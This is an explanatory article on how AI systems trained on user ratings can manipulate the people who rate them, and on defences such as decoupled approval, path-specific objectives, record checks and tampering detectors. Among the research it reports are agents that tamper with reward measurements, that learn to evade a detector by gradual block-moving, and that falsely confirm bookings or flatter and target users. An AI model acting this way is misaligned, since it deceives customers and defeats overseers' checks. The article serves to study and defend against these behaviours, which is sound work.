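The later figures also come only from people who answered the second survey. A developer who asks customers again a month later will probably get fewer replies, which could distort the average in either direction. Customers who discovered a failure may be eager to complain, or they may have stopped being customers and deleted the company's emails.

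Memory is another problem. A customer who contacted three companies in one week may not remember a month later which agent promised what. She may then answer from a general impression of the company, or from her memory of her first rating, and the second report will add little.

Delay is also inconvenient for developers. If a company updates its model as often as Cursor does, reports that arrive after a month will describe a version it replaced long ago, and the current version may have different faults.

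### What teaching evaluations show

University courses allow a large-scale comparison of immediate reports with later results. Students rate their professors at the end of a course, and many universities use the ratings when deciding promotions. Professors can raise their ratings by grading generously or covering less material. Some of what students learn shows only later, when they take courses that build on the first one.

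*Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) uses records of 10,534 students at the US Air Force Academy. The academy assigns students to professors at random, so good students can't seek out good professors. Everyone in a course takes the same exams, and in mathematics each professor marks particular questions for all the students, which prevents professors from favouring their own. Students must also take the later courses, even if they did badly in the first one.

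The researchers estimated how much each calculus professor raised students' results in calculus and in the later courses that require it. Professors' rankings in student evaluations had a correlation of 0.36 with their rankings for calculus results and −0.31 with their rankings for results in later courses. The professor whose students did worst in later courses ranked sixth in the evaluations.

Students of less experienced professors did better in calculus but worse afterwards. Carrell and West speculate that these professors may have taught more closely to the exam, which every professor saw in advance, while more experienced ones gave students a broader understanding.

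The negative correlation is less secure than it looks. The rankings for current and later results had a correlation of −0.68, but the variances and covariance that Carrell and West estimated for the underlying effects imply a correlation of only about −0.15. The covariance was not statistically significant, and the effects differed between subjects. In an earlier version of the paper, Carrell and West summarised the evidence across all subjects more cautiously, calling evaluations "poor predictors" of later achievement.

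Later studies disagree about the direction of the relationship. *Evaluating students' evaluations of professors* (Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari, 2014) also used random assignment, at Bocconi University in Milan, and again found that professors whose students did better in later courses received worse evaluations. The evaluations varied with the weather too.

De Vlieger, Jacob and Stange (2019), in *Measuring Instructor Effectiveness in Higher Education*, studied more than 2,000 algebra instructors at the University of Phoenix, a for-profit university. Contrary to Carrell and West, they found that instructors who improved results in the current course tended to improve them in the next one too. But the evaluations correlated little with instructors' effect on the next course.

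*Instructor Value-Added in Post-Secondary Education* (Warnick, Light and Yim, 2025) compares student evaluations of instructors at Texas Tech University with the instructors' effects on two later results. The evaluations had a mildly positive correlation with instructors' effects on grades in the following semester and no correlation with their effects on earnings six years after students entered college. The evaluations were nearly twice as strongly correlated with how generously instructors graded as with their effects on later grades. Students at Texas Tech choose their instructors, which the researchers corrected for by comparing students who had taken similar courses before. When they tested this method at Purdue University, it ranked instructors much as a method based on random assignment did.

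These studies don't settle whether professors who please their students tend to harm them. But none of the studies found that evaluations predicted later results well, and a company that judged an AI tutor by end-of-course ratings should expect those ratings to be similarly poor predictors.

Students' ratings of their teachers seem to change little when they are asked again later. Marsh and Hocevar (1991) recount that Overall and Marsh had the same students rate their teachers at the end of a course and again at least a year after graduation. The average ratings were nearly the same, and the two sets of class averages correlated at 0.83. Aleamoni (1999) cites older surveys in which alumni who had left five to ten years earlier rated instructors much as current students did, though he notes that representative samples of former students are very hard to get.

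Marsh and Hocevar take this stability as an answer to critics who say that students only appreciate good teaching later. It does show that the first ratings didn't just reflect a passing mood. But if the later studies are right that first ratings are weak evidence of long-term results, a second rating that closely matches the first can't be much stronger evidence. This is an inference, because the two kinds of study cover different universities and nobody asked the Air Force students to rate their calculus professors again after the engineering courses.

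The small size of the effects makes this plausible. At the Air Force Academy, a professor one standard deviation better than average raised students' results by about 0.05 standard deviations, or around 0.6% of the points in the calculus course. The effect on later courses was about as large. Researchers can detect an effect this small by averaging over thousands of students, but no student could notice it in her own grades. A student who struggled in aeronautical engineering would be more likely to blame her engineering professor than the person who had taught her calculus.

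### Training on later results

Recent experiments show why developers might want to train on later results and how far they are from doing so with real customers' reports. In *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a small language model served simulated shoppers and learned each night from their reactions. Some shoppers thanked it or complained, while others gave up politely, replied vaguely or left without a word.

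In two of the five runs, the model scored 55 and 57 on a daily exam after two weeks, close to the 62 of a version that learned from the true results. In the other three, its score fell to between 0 and 3 on the first day and never recovered. In each of those three runs, one to three polite goodbyes were counted as successes on the first night, and nearly everything the model learned afterwards came from failed attempts. One of the shoppers had wanted loafers for under $60, and the model had bought him nothing. Checking the order history would have revealed the failure without anyone asking him.

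*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) trained agents to run simulated businesses, using records of what happened instead of anyone's opinion. The simulation could return to a particular morning and try four different continuations with the same history and the same chance events, so any difference in the results came from the agent's decisions. Real customers who report a month later still have to guess how much of the outcome the agent caused, because they have seen only one version of events.

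## Ways to make human reports harder to manipulate

Developers can stop rewarding an AI system for swaying the people who report on its results, and they can compare those reports with evidence that the system doesn't influence. They can't isolate reporters from the system, and every measure below blocks some routes of influence but leaves others open.

### Keeping reports out of training

The simplest change is to train the system on other signals, such as expert ratings, and use customers' reports only to evaluate the finished version. Training then no longer reinforces replies because customers liked them. Meta partially adopted this approach by using models of user feedback only to help rank its social chatbots' candidate replies.

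Reports still shape the system if the developer uses them to decide what to release. Suppose new versions vary in quality, which moves their average rating by a standard deviation of 0.1 stars. They also vary by chance in how much they sway customers, which independently moves the rating by the same amount. If the developer tests two versions and keeps the better-rated one, the rating rises by about 0.08 stars on average, and half of that gain comes from swaying customers. After ten such choices, each between two variants of the previous winner, the rating is up by about 0.8 stars, of which only 0.4 come from better quality.

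This pressure is weaker if other evidence can overrule the ratings. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to let its expert testers' doubts do this. The developer can also keep one measurement that she never uses to choose between versions. For example, she could pick a version by its thumbs-up rate and then check it against refund records. But if she picks another version each time the records look bad, she is selecting on the records too.

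Leaving reports out of training also has a cost, because hired annotators may not share users' priorities, as Han and colleagues argue.

### Decoupled approval

When a user rates the reply she has just received, a reply that sways her raises its own score. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, break this link by collecting ratings of actions that the system didn't necessarily take. Their method repeats four steps:

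1. In a situation *s*, the system picks an action *a* and carries it out.
2. It independently picks a second action *k*, the query, with the same probabilities.
3. A supervisor rates how good *k* would be in that situation, including its later consequences.
4. Training uses the rating to make *k* more or less likely.

The update rule is

new parameters = old parameters + *α* × *d* × ∇ log *π*(*k* | *s*)

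Here *π*(*k* | *s*) is the probability that the system picks *k* in situation *s*, and the term with ∇ is the direction in which to change the model's parameters to make *k* more likely. The recorded rating *d* and the step size *α* determine how far the parameters move. If *k* always equaled *a*, this would be an ordinary reinforcement learning rule.

The action may distort the rating, as long as it would shift the rating of every possible query by the same amount. The system picks *k* independently of *a*, so the shift is as likely to affect one query as another. Its effects then cancel on average, because probabilities must add up to one, so training can't make every action more likely at once.

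Suppose a support agent can either be frank with a customer or flatter her. In a neutral mood, she would rate frankness 0.8 and flattery 0.5, but being flattered adds 0.5 to whatever she rates next. Under ordinary training, flattery is rated 1.0 and frankness 0.8, so training favours flattery. Under decoupled approval, if the agent flatters half the time, both ratings rise by 0.25 on average. Frankness is then rated 1.05 and flattery 0.75, so training favours frankness.

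Uesato and colleagues think their assumption is too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call "self-aggrandizing actions", which specifically raise the ratings of queries about themselves. Suppose being flattered makes the customer rate only flattery higher. If the agent flatters with probability *p*, flattery's average rating is 0.5 + 0.5*p*, while frankness still gets 0.8. Training then favours flattery when *p* is above 60% and discourages it when *p* is lower. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the method may keep working if such actions are rare enough, but they haven't proved it.

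Misleading claims are likely to violate the assumption. If an agent has told a customer that her router is fine, she will probably give a low rating to a proposed reply that blames the router and a high rating to one that agrees with what she believes.

The researchers tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The simulation stores each rating as the distance between two blocks, and the agent can raise the rating by pushing the blocks.

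| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average task score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward, which the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% was presumably accidental. Most of the improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning came from using approval. The supervisor's approval already takes an action's long-term value into account, so the agent optimises one action at a time and has no reason to set up later chances to tamper. Decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering. The approval came from a neural network trained on the true reward, and no people took part.

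A developer could show a real customer a reply that the agent did not send and ask her to rate it. This would be hard, since she would have to imagine where the reply would have led. The method also can't be combined with hindsight reports, because she can only learn the outcome of the reply she received. It suits expert supervisors better than customers, and is little help to a developer who uses reports to find out whether a problem was solved.

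### Path-specific objectives

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes a broader approach that includes decoupled approval as a special case. It calls part of an agent's environment delicate if the state it should be in is hard to specify and deliberately influencing it can easily do harm. A user's preferences are one example. The agent's training then counts only the effects of its actions that don't pass through the delicate part.

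Applied to customer reports, the method would work roughly as follows. The developer chooses a default way for the agent to behave, such as a plain scripted conversation, and predicts the customer's mood and beliefs after it. She then predicts how the customer would rate the outcome that the real agent achieved if she were in that default state of mind:

score = predicted report, given the actual outcome and the reporter's state after the default conversation

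Training on this score removes the reward for flattery, because the score leaves out the mood that flattery creates. In the earlier example of a system with ten hours to work, an hour of pleasing the customer would not raise the score, so the system would spend all ten hours on the job.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate the uninfluenced state. The developer can simulate how the state would develop if the agent followed a trusted policy, apply a rule for how it usually changes, or freeze it at its starting value. Freezing is easiest, but it would be a poor choice for a tutor, whose students are supposed to think differently afterwards.

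In one of the paper's simulations, an agent's goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and earns a reward of 10. An agent trained with a path-specific objective takes the long way round and earns 1. But if the person ends up in the river by accident, that agent takes the short path.

The agent therefore has no incentive to create the helpful situation, but it will take advantage of one that already exists. A support agent trained this way would have no reason to persuade a customer that her refund had arrived. It would also have no reason to correct her if she already mistakenly believed it had, because the score doesn't reward honest explanations. The developer would have to reward those separately.

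A second simulation involved a system that recommends articles to users, who become more interested in whatever topics it shows them. Path-specific objectives slowed the change in users' preferences but didn't stop it, and even random recommendations caused some change. The method didn't meaningfully reduce accuracy and added less than 15% to training time. Farquhar and colleagues say it is safe only if the delicate part is stable, meaning that unintended influence on it is unlikely to do harm. They consider this hard to prove.

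The main difficulty is modeling how an uninfluenced reporter would respond. A developer can never observe a customer who has the outcome of one conversation but the state of mind left by another, so she can't check the model's predictions directly. If she builds the model from ratings that customers gave a flattering agent, its predictions may include the effect of the flattery.

### Checking reports against records

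Developers can avoid modelling the customer's mind when an outside record shows what happened. An airline's booking system or a bank's refund log is useful because an agent can't change it just by persuading someone.

In a hypothetical example, a travel company tests two versions of a booking agent on 1,000 customers each, all of whom want a flight. After each conversation, the company surveys the customer on whether the agent booked the flight. It then looks up each customer in the airline's records, which the agent can't edit.

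| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who report a booking | 820 | 910 |
| – booking found in the airline's records | 800 | 760 |
| – no booking found | 20 | 150 |
| Bookings that customers did not report | 10 | 5 |
| Actual bookings | 810 | 765 |

The new version is nine percentage points better according to customers' reports, but four and a half points worse according to the airline's records. Among customers who report a booking, the share who don't have one has risen from 2.4% to 16.5%.

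The company should compare the records customer by customer, because errors can cancel out in the totals. It should also read some of the 150 conversations before blaming the agent, because the airline may have recorded a name differently or been slow to update its system, though such problems should affect both versions about equally. If the conversations show that the agent confirmed bookings after its booking tool returned an error, the company has found the cause.

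The company could check a random 200 of the 910 reported bookings instead of looking up everyone. This would estimate the missing share with a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points, easily small enough to distinguish 16.5% from 2.4%.

Records leave out some of what the company needs to know. If the agent talks a customer out of flying, as Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to do, the airline's database contains no booking and the customer doesn't report one, so comparing her report with the database doesn't reveal the problem. The database also doesn't show whether a cheaper flight was available. If the company rewards the agent for entries in the database, the agent may book flights that customers don't want, so the company also needs to compare each booking with the customer's request and check that the customer didn't cancel it.

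Some companies already use behavioural records in live products. T-Tech compared its support agents partly by whether customers contacted support again, and Cursor tracks whether edits stay in the code. Charming the user is less likely to improve these measures than to improve a rating, but a customer may also not come back because they have given up. T-Tech's comparison didn't test whether repeat contact would stay reliable if the company trained an agent on it.

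### Asking people the system has not influenced

Tutoring, legal advice and creative work often leave no useful record. The developer can instead show the result to someone who never spoke to the system. This reviewer receives the customer's original request and the finished work, such as a tax return or repaired program, but not the agent's messages. The agent therefore can't flatter or reassure her, or tailor its conduct to her weaknesses.

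A reviewer who sees only the result can still be misled. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, evaluators accepted faulty programs that passed every test they thought to run. A system trained on reviewers' verdicts can learn the mistakes that reviewers have in common. A reviewer may also miss a need that the customer mentioned only during the conversation. If she reads the conversation to find out, it may persuade her too, even though the flattery in it is addressed to the customer.

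Independent review is no help when the conversation is the service, as in therapy, and it requires skilled labour.

#### Surveying a random sample

An independent survey lets the developer learn customers' views without letting the agent decide who answers. An outside organisation draws a random sample from the list of everyone who contacted the service, including those who left partway through. It contacts them at a fixed time and follows up with those who don't reply. The agent shouldn't be able to identify who is in the sample, since it could learn to treat those customers better.

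This greatly reduces the agent's control over who reports and when, but customers can still decline to answer. If 70% of the sample respond and 80% of them are satisfied, the satisfied share of the whole sample lies between 56%, if everyone who didn't respond is dissatisfied, and 86%, if they are all satisfied. With a 20% response rate, the range would be 16% to 96%. Much of the cost of a good survey therefore goes into persuading reluctant people to answer.

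The survey also doesn't undo the agent's influence on the customer during the conversation. A customer who wrongly believes that her repair worked will tell the outside organisation the same thing, unless the organisation asks after she has discovered the problem.

### Looking for targeting

Manipulating 2% of users hardly affects a chatbot's average rating, as the earlier example showed. A developer can look for such manipulation by comparing results across small groups of users and reading the conversations with the highest and lowest ratings. The highest-rated conversations matter because users who welcome harmful encouragement rate it highly. Groups whose ratings improve sharply without a similar improvement in outcomes deserve particular attention.

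The practical difficulty is knowing how to divide the users. Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to target people by their favourite colour, which no company would think to audit. Dividing users in a hundred different ways also produces false alarms, since about five comparisons would pass the usual 5% significance threshold by chance. Reading conversations at random is slow, because only about two in every 100 would involve users from a group that makes up 2% of the total.

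A more direct test, which Williams and colleagues used, is to give the system the same request several times and change only what it is told about the user. The developer can then see a difference in its advice by comparing two replies. She still has to guess which details matter, but she can try many of them with little effort.

She can also give the system less information, for instance by removing stored memories and customer profiles. This makes targeting harder but doesn't prevent it, because a chatbot can still pick up clues from the conversation, as the one in Williams and colleagues' study did.

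Removing information can even spread the harm to all users, as it did with Zhang and colleagues' chatbot, but the developer then no longer has to guess which group to examine. Removing information also makes the service less personal. For example, a support agent might ask a customer to explain the same fault again.

### Detecting tampering automatically

Record checks and human reviews are too expensive to cover every case, so researchers have tried to build detectors that flag false successes automatically. Roger and colleagues begin with a language model that can predict measurements, including tampered ones. To predict them well, the model may have to represent whether tampering occurred, and a detector might be able to read this from the model's internal activity.

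The benchmarks divide the data into trusted and untrusted cases. The trusted cases are easy ones in which every measurement matches the true outcome. The untrusted cases are harder, and some are fake successes, where all the measurements look good but the outcome is bad. The detector has to score real successes higher than fake ones without being given the true outcomes of the untrusted cases. The researchers measure its performance by the AUROC, which is the probability that it scores a random real success higher than a random fake one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

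| Dataset | Outcome | Measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | After a short program runs, a diamond is still in a list | Three properties that the program prints |
| Generated stories | An AI in a story meets its profit target | GPT-4's predictions of what an auditor would find in three checks |
| Text properties | A text meets a certain condition | Three features of an edited version of the text |
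| Function correctness | A Python function is correct | Five to ten tests |

The most promising technique uses cases where measurements disagree. If an agent hacks one of two security cameras watching a diamond, one picture shows the diamond and the other doesn't, which suggests a failed attempt to tamper. Researchers train a simple classifier on the model's internal activity to separate such cases from consistent ones in the trusted data. They then apply it to cases where every measurement looks good, hoping that successful tampering resembles failed tampering.

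This classifier scored 0.93 on the diamond data. A second classifier, trained to tell trusted successes from untrusted ones in the hope that fakes would look more unusual, scored 0.91. A third technique, exclusion fine-tuning, scored 0.89. It trains the model to predict whether all the measurements will look good, but leaves out the untrusted successes so that the model doesn't learn to treat tampering as a way to succeed.

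The disagreement technique also did best on the stories and beat simple methods on text properties, but was well short of perfect on both. On function correctness, no technique beat the simple methods. Roger and colleagues point out that a failed test there usually indicates an ordinary bug, so disagreement between tests is weak evidence of tampering.

A detector with a score of 0.93 can still raise many false alarms. If the scores it gives to real and fake successes follow bell curves of equal width, a detector that catches 95% of the fakes also flags about a third of the real successes. In the diamond training data, real successes outnumber fakes four to one, so most of the flagged cases would be real successes.

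The disagreement technique also failed on a version of the stories that stated whether the auditor would find evidence of tampering. The classifier apparently learned to predict whether the auditor would find evidence rather than whether tampering had occurred. Such a classifier would miss tampering skilful enough to escape the auditor's notice.

#### What happens when a system trains against a detector

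Roger and colleagues used fixed data, so nothing in their experiments was trying to evade detection. In experiments with apple-collecting agents, Uesato and colleagues trained a detector that caught an earlier tampering agent in 98% of its episodes, then penalised a new agent whenever the detector fired. The new agent learned to evade the detector by moving both blocks a little at a time. It tampered in 84% of episodes, and in 46% it did so without the detector ending the episode. The judge filters that Williams and colleagues used on conversations had similar weaknesses.

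Uesato and colleagues suggest using a detector to decide whether to release a system, which creates less pressure to evade the detector than training the system against it does. They also recommend combining detectors with methods such as decoupled approval, so that training doesn't encourage the tampering that the detector misses.

#### Later work on detection

Later results are mixed. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer correctly when a prompt contained one set of names and to use a faulty rule when it contained another. Their detectors learned from easy examples of correct behaviour and then had to flag faulty behaviour on harder questions with new names. The best detector averaged 0.94 on Mistral 7B but only 0.79 on Llama 3.1 8B. This detector could also use the unlabelled test data, which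 made its task easier.

No detector worked across all models and tasks, and several were close to chance on some tasks. Johnston and colleagues conclude that such detectors may be useful when little is at stake. They used different data than Roger and colleagues did, so their scores don't show whether anyone has improved on the original benchmarks.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has since published more realistic test data. Its *MALT* dataset (2025) contains 10,919 labelled records of AI agents working on software and research problems, covering 21 models. METR released 7,179 of the records publicly so that others can measure how accurately their monitors detect bad behaviour. It reports that monitors built from current AI systems have already helped to find such incidents, both at AI companies and in its own evaluations. Because the tasks concern software and research,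 a monitor that does well on them might still miss an agent that charms a customer.

Researchers also disagree about how much the approach can achieve. *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization* argues that tampering has a particular structure that could make it easier to detect than a supervisor's other errors. A commenter on the forum post *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection* objects that developers can't build robust, redundant measurements for most important tasks they want AI systems to do. Customer surveys seem to support the objection, since a survey can be short and depend entirely on one person's impression.

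### Whether people can supply trusted data

The benchmarks did not test detection with human reporters. Their measurements are printed values, test results and answers from language models, and the auditor in the stories is fictional.

To build trusted data from customer reports, a developer would need cases where she knows the reports match the outcomes. She could use reports she has checked against records, such as bookings confirmed by the airline. She could also use reports on an older system never trained on ratings, although even that system may have swayed its customers somewhat. Roger and colleagues warn that if people judge what counts as the truth, they can be fooled too.

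Trusted data of this kind would consist mostly of simple, checkable services. A detector trained on it would have to generalise to advice or tutoring, where the developer most needs the detector and can't check whether it works. The benchmarks require detectors to generalise from easy cases to harder ones, but always within the same kind of task.

Redundant measurements are a further problem because the best technique relies on cases where tampering fails and leaves the measurements in disagreement. If an agent convinces a customer that a repair worked, she will probably click thumbs-up, give five stars and write a friendly comment. These three measurements agree because they all come from the same false belief. A developer would get more informative disagreements by combining the customer's report with a record and an independent review, which don't change when the customer is deceived.

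A partial trusted set therefore seems possible for services with good records. But for those services, checking a random sample directly may be simpler than building a detector, and it gives an estimate whose error the developer can calculate.

### The measures compared

| Measure | What it blocks | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports used only for evaluation | Training on swayed ratings | Selection between versions | Less information about users' needs |
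| Decoupled approval | Rewards for influence that shifts all ratings equally | Actions that raise their own ratings | Supervisors must judge actions not taken |
| Path-specific objectives | Rewards for changing the reporter's state | Side effects and modelling errors | A model of the uninfluenced reporter |
| Record checks | False reports of recorded facts | Anything not recorded | Access to records and matching |
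| Independent reviewers | Flattery, reassurance and targeting | Results that look better than they are | Skilled labour |
| Independent random survey | The system's choice of who reports and when | Flattery, false beliefs and non-response | Follow-up and delay |
| Audits of small groups | Targeting hidden by averages | Groups nobody thinks to check | Many conversations to read |
| Less information about users | Targeting based on profiles | Clues in the conversation, and manipulation of everyone | A less personal service |
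| Tampering detectors | Fake successes that resemble known tampering | Tampering that evades the detector | Trusted data and false alarms |
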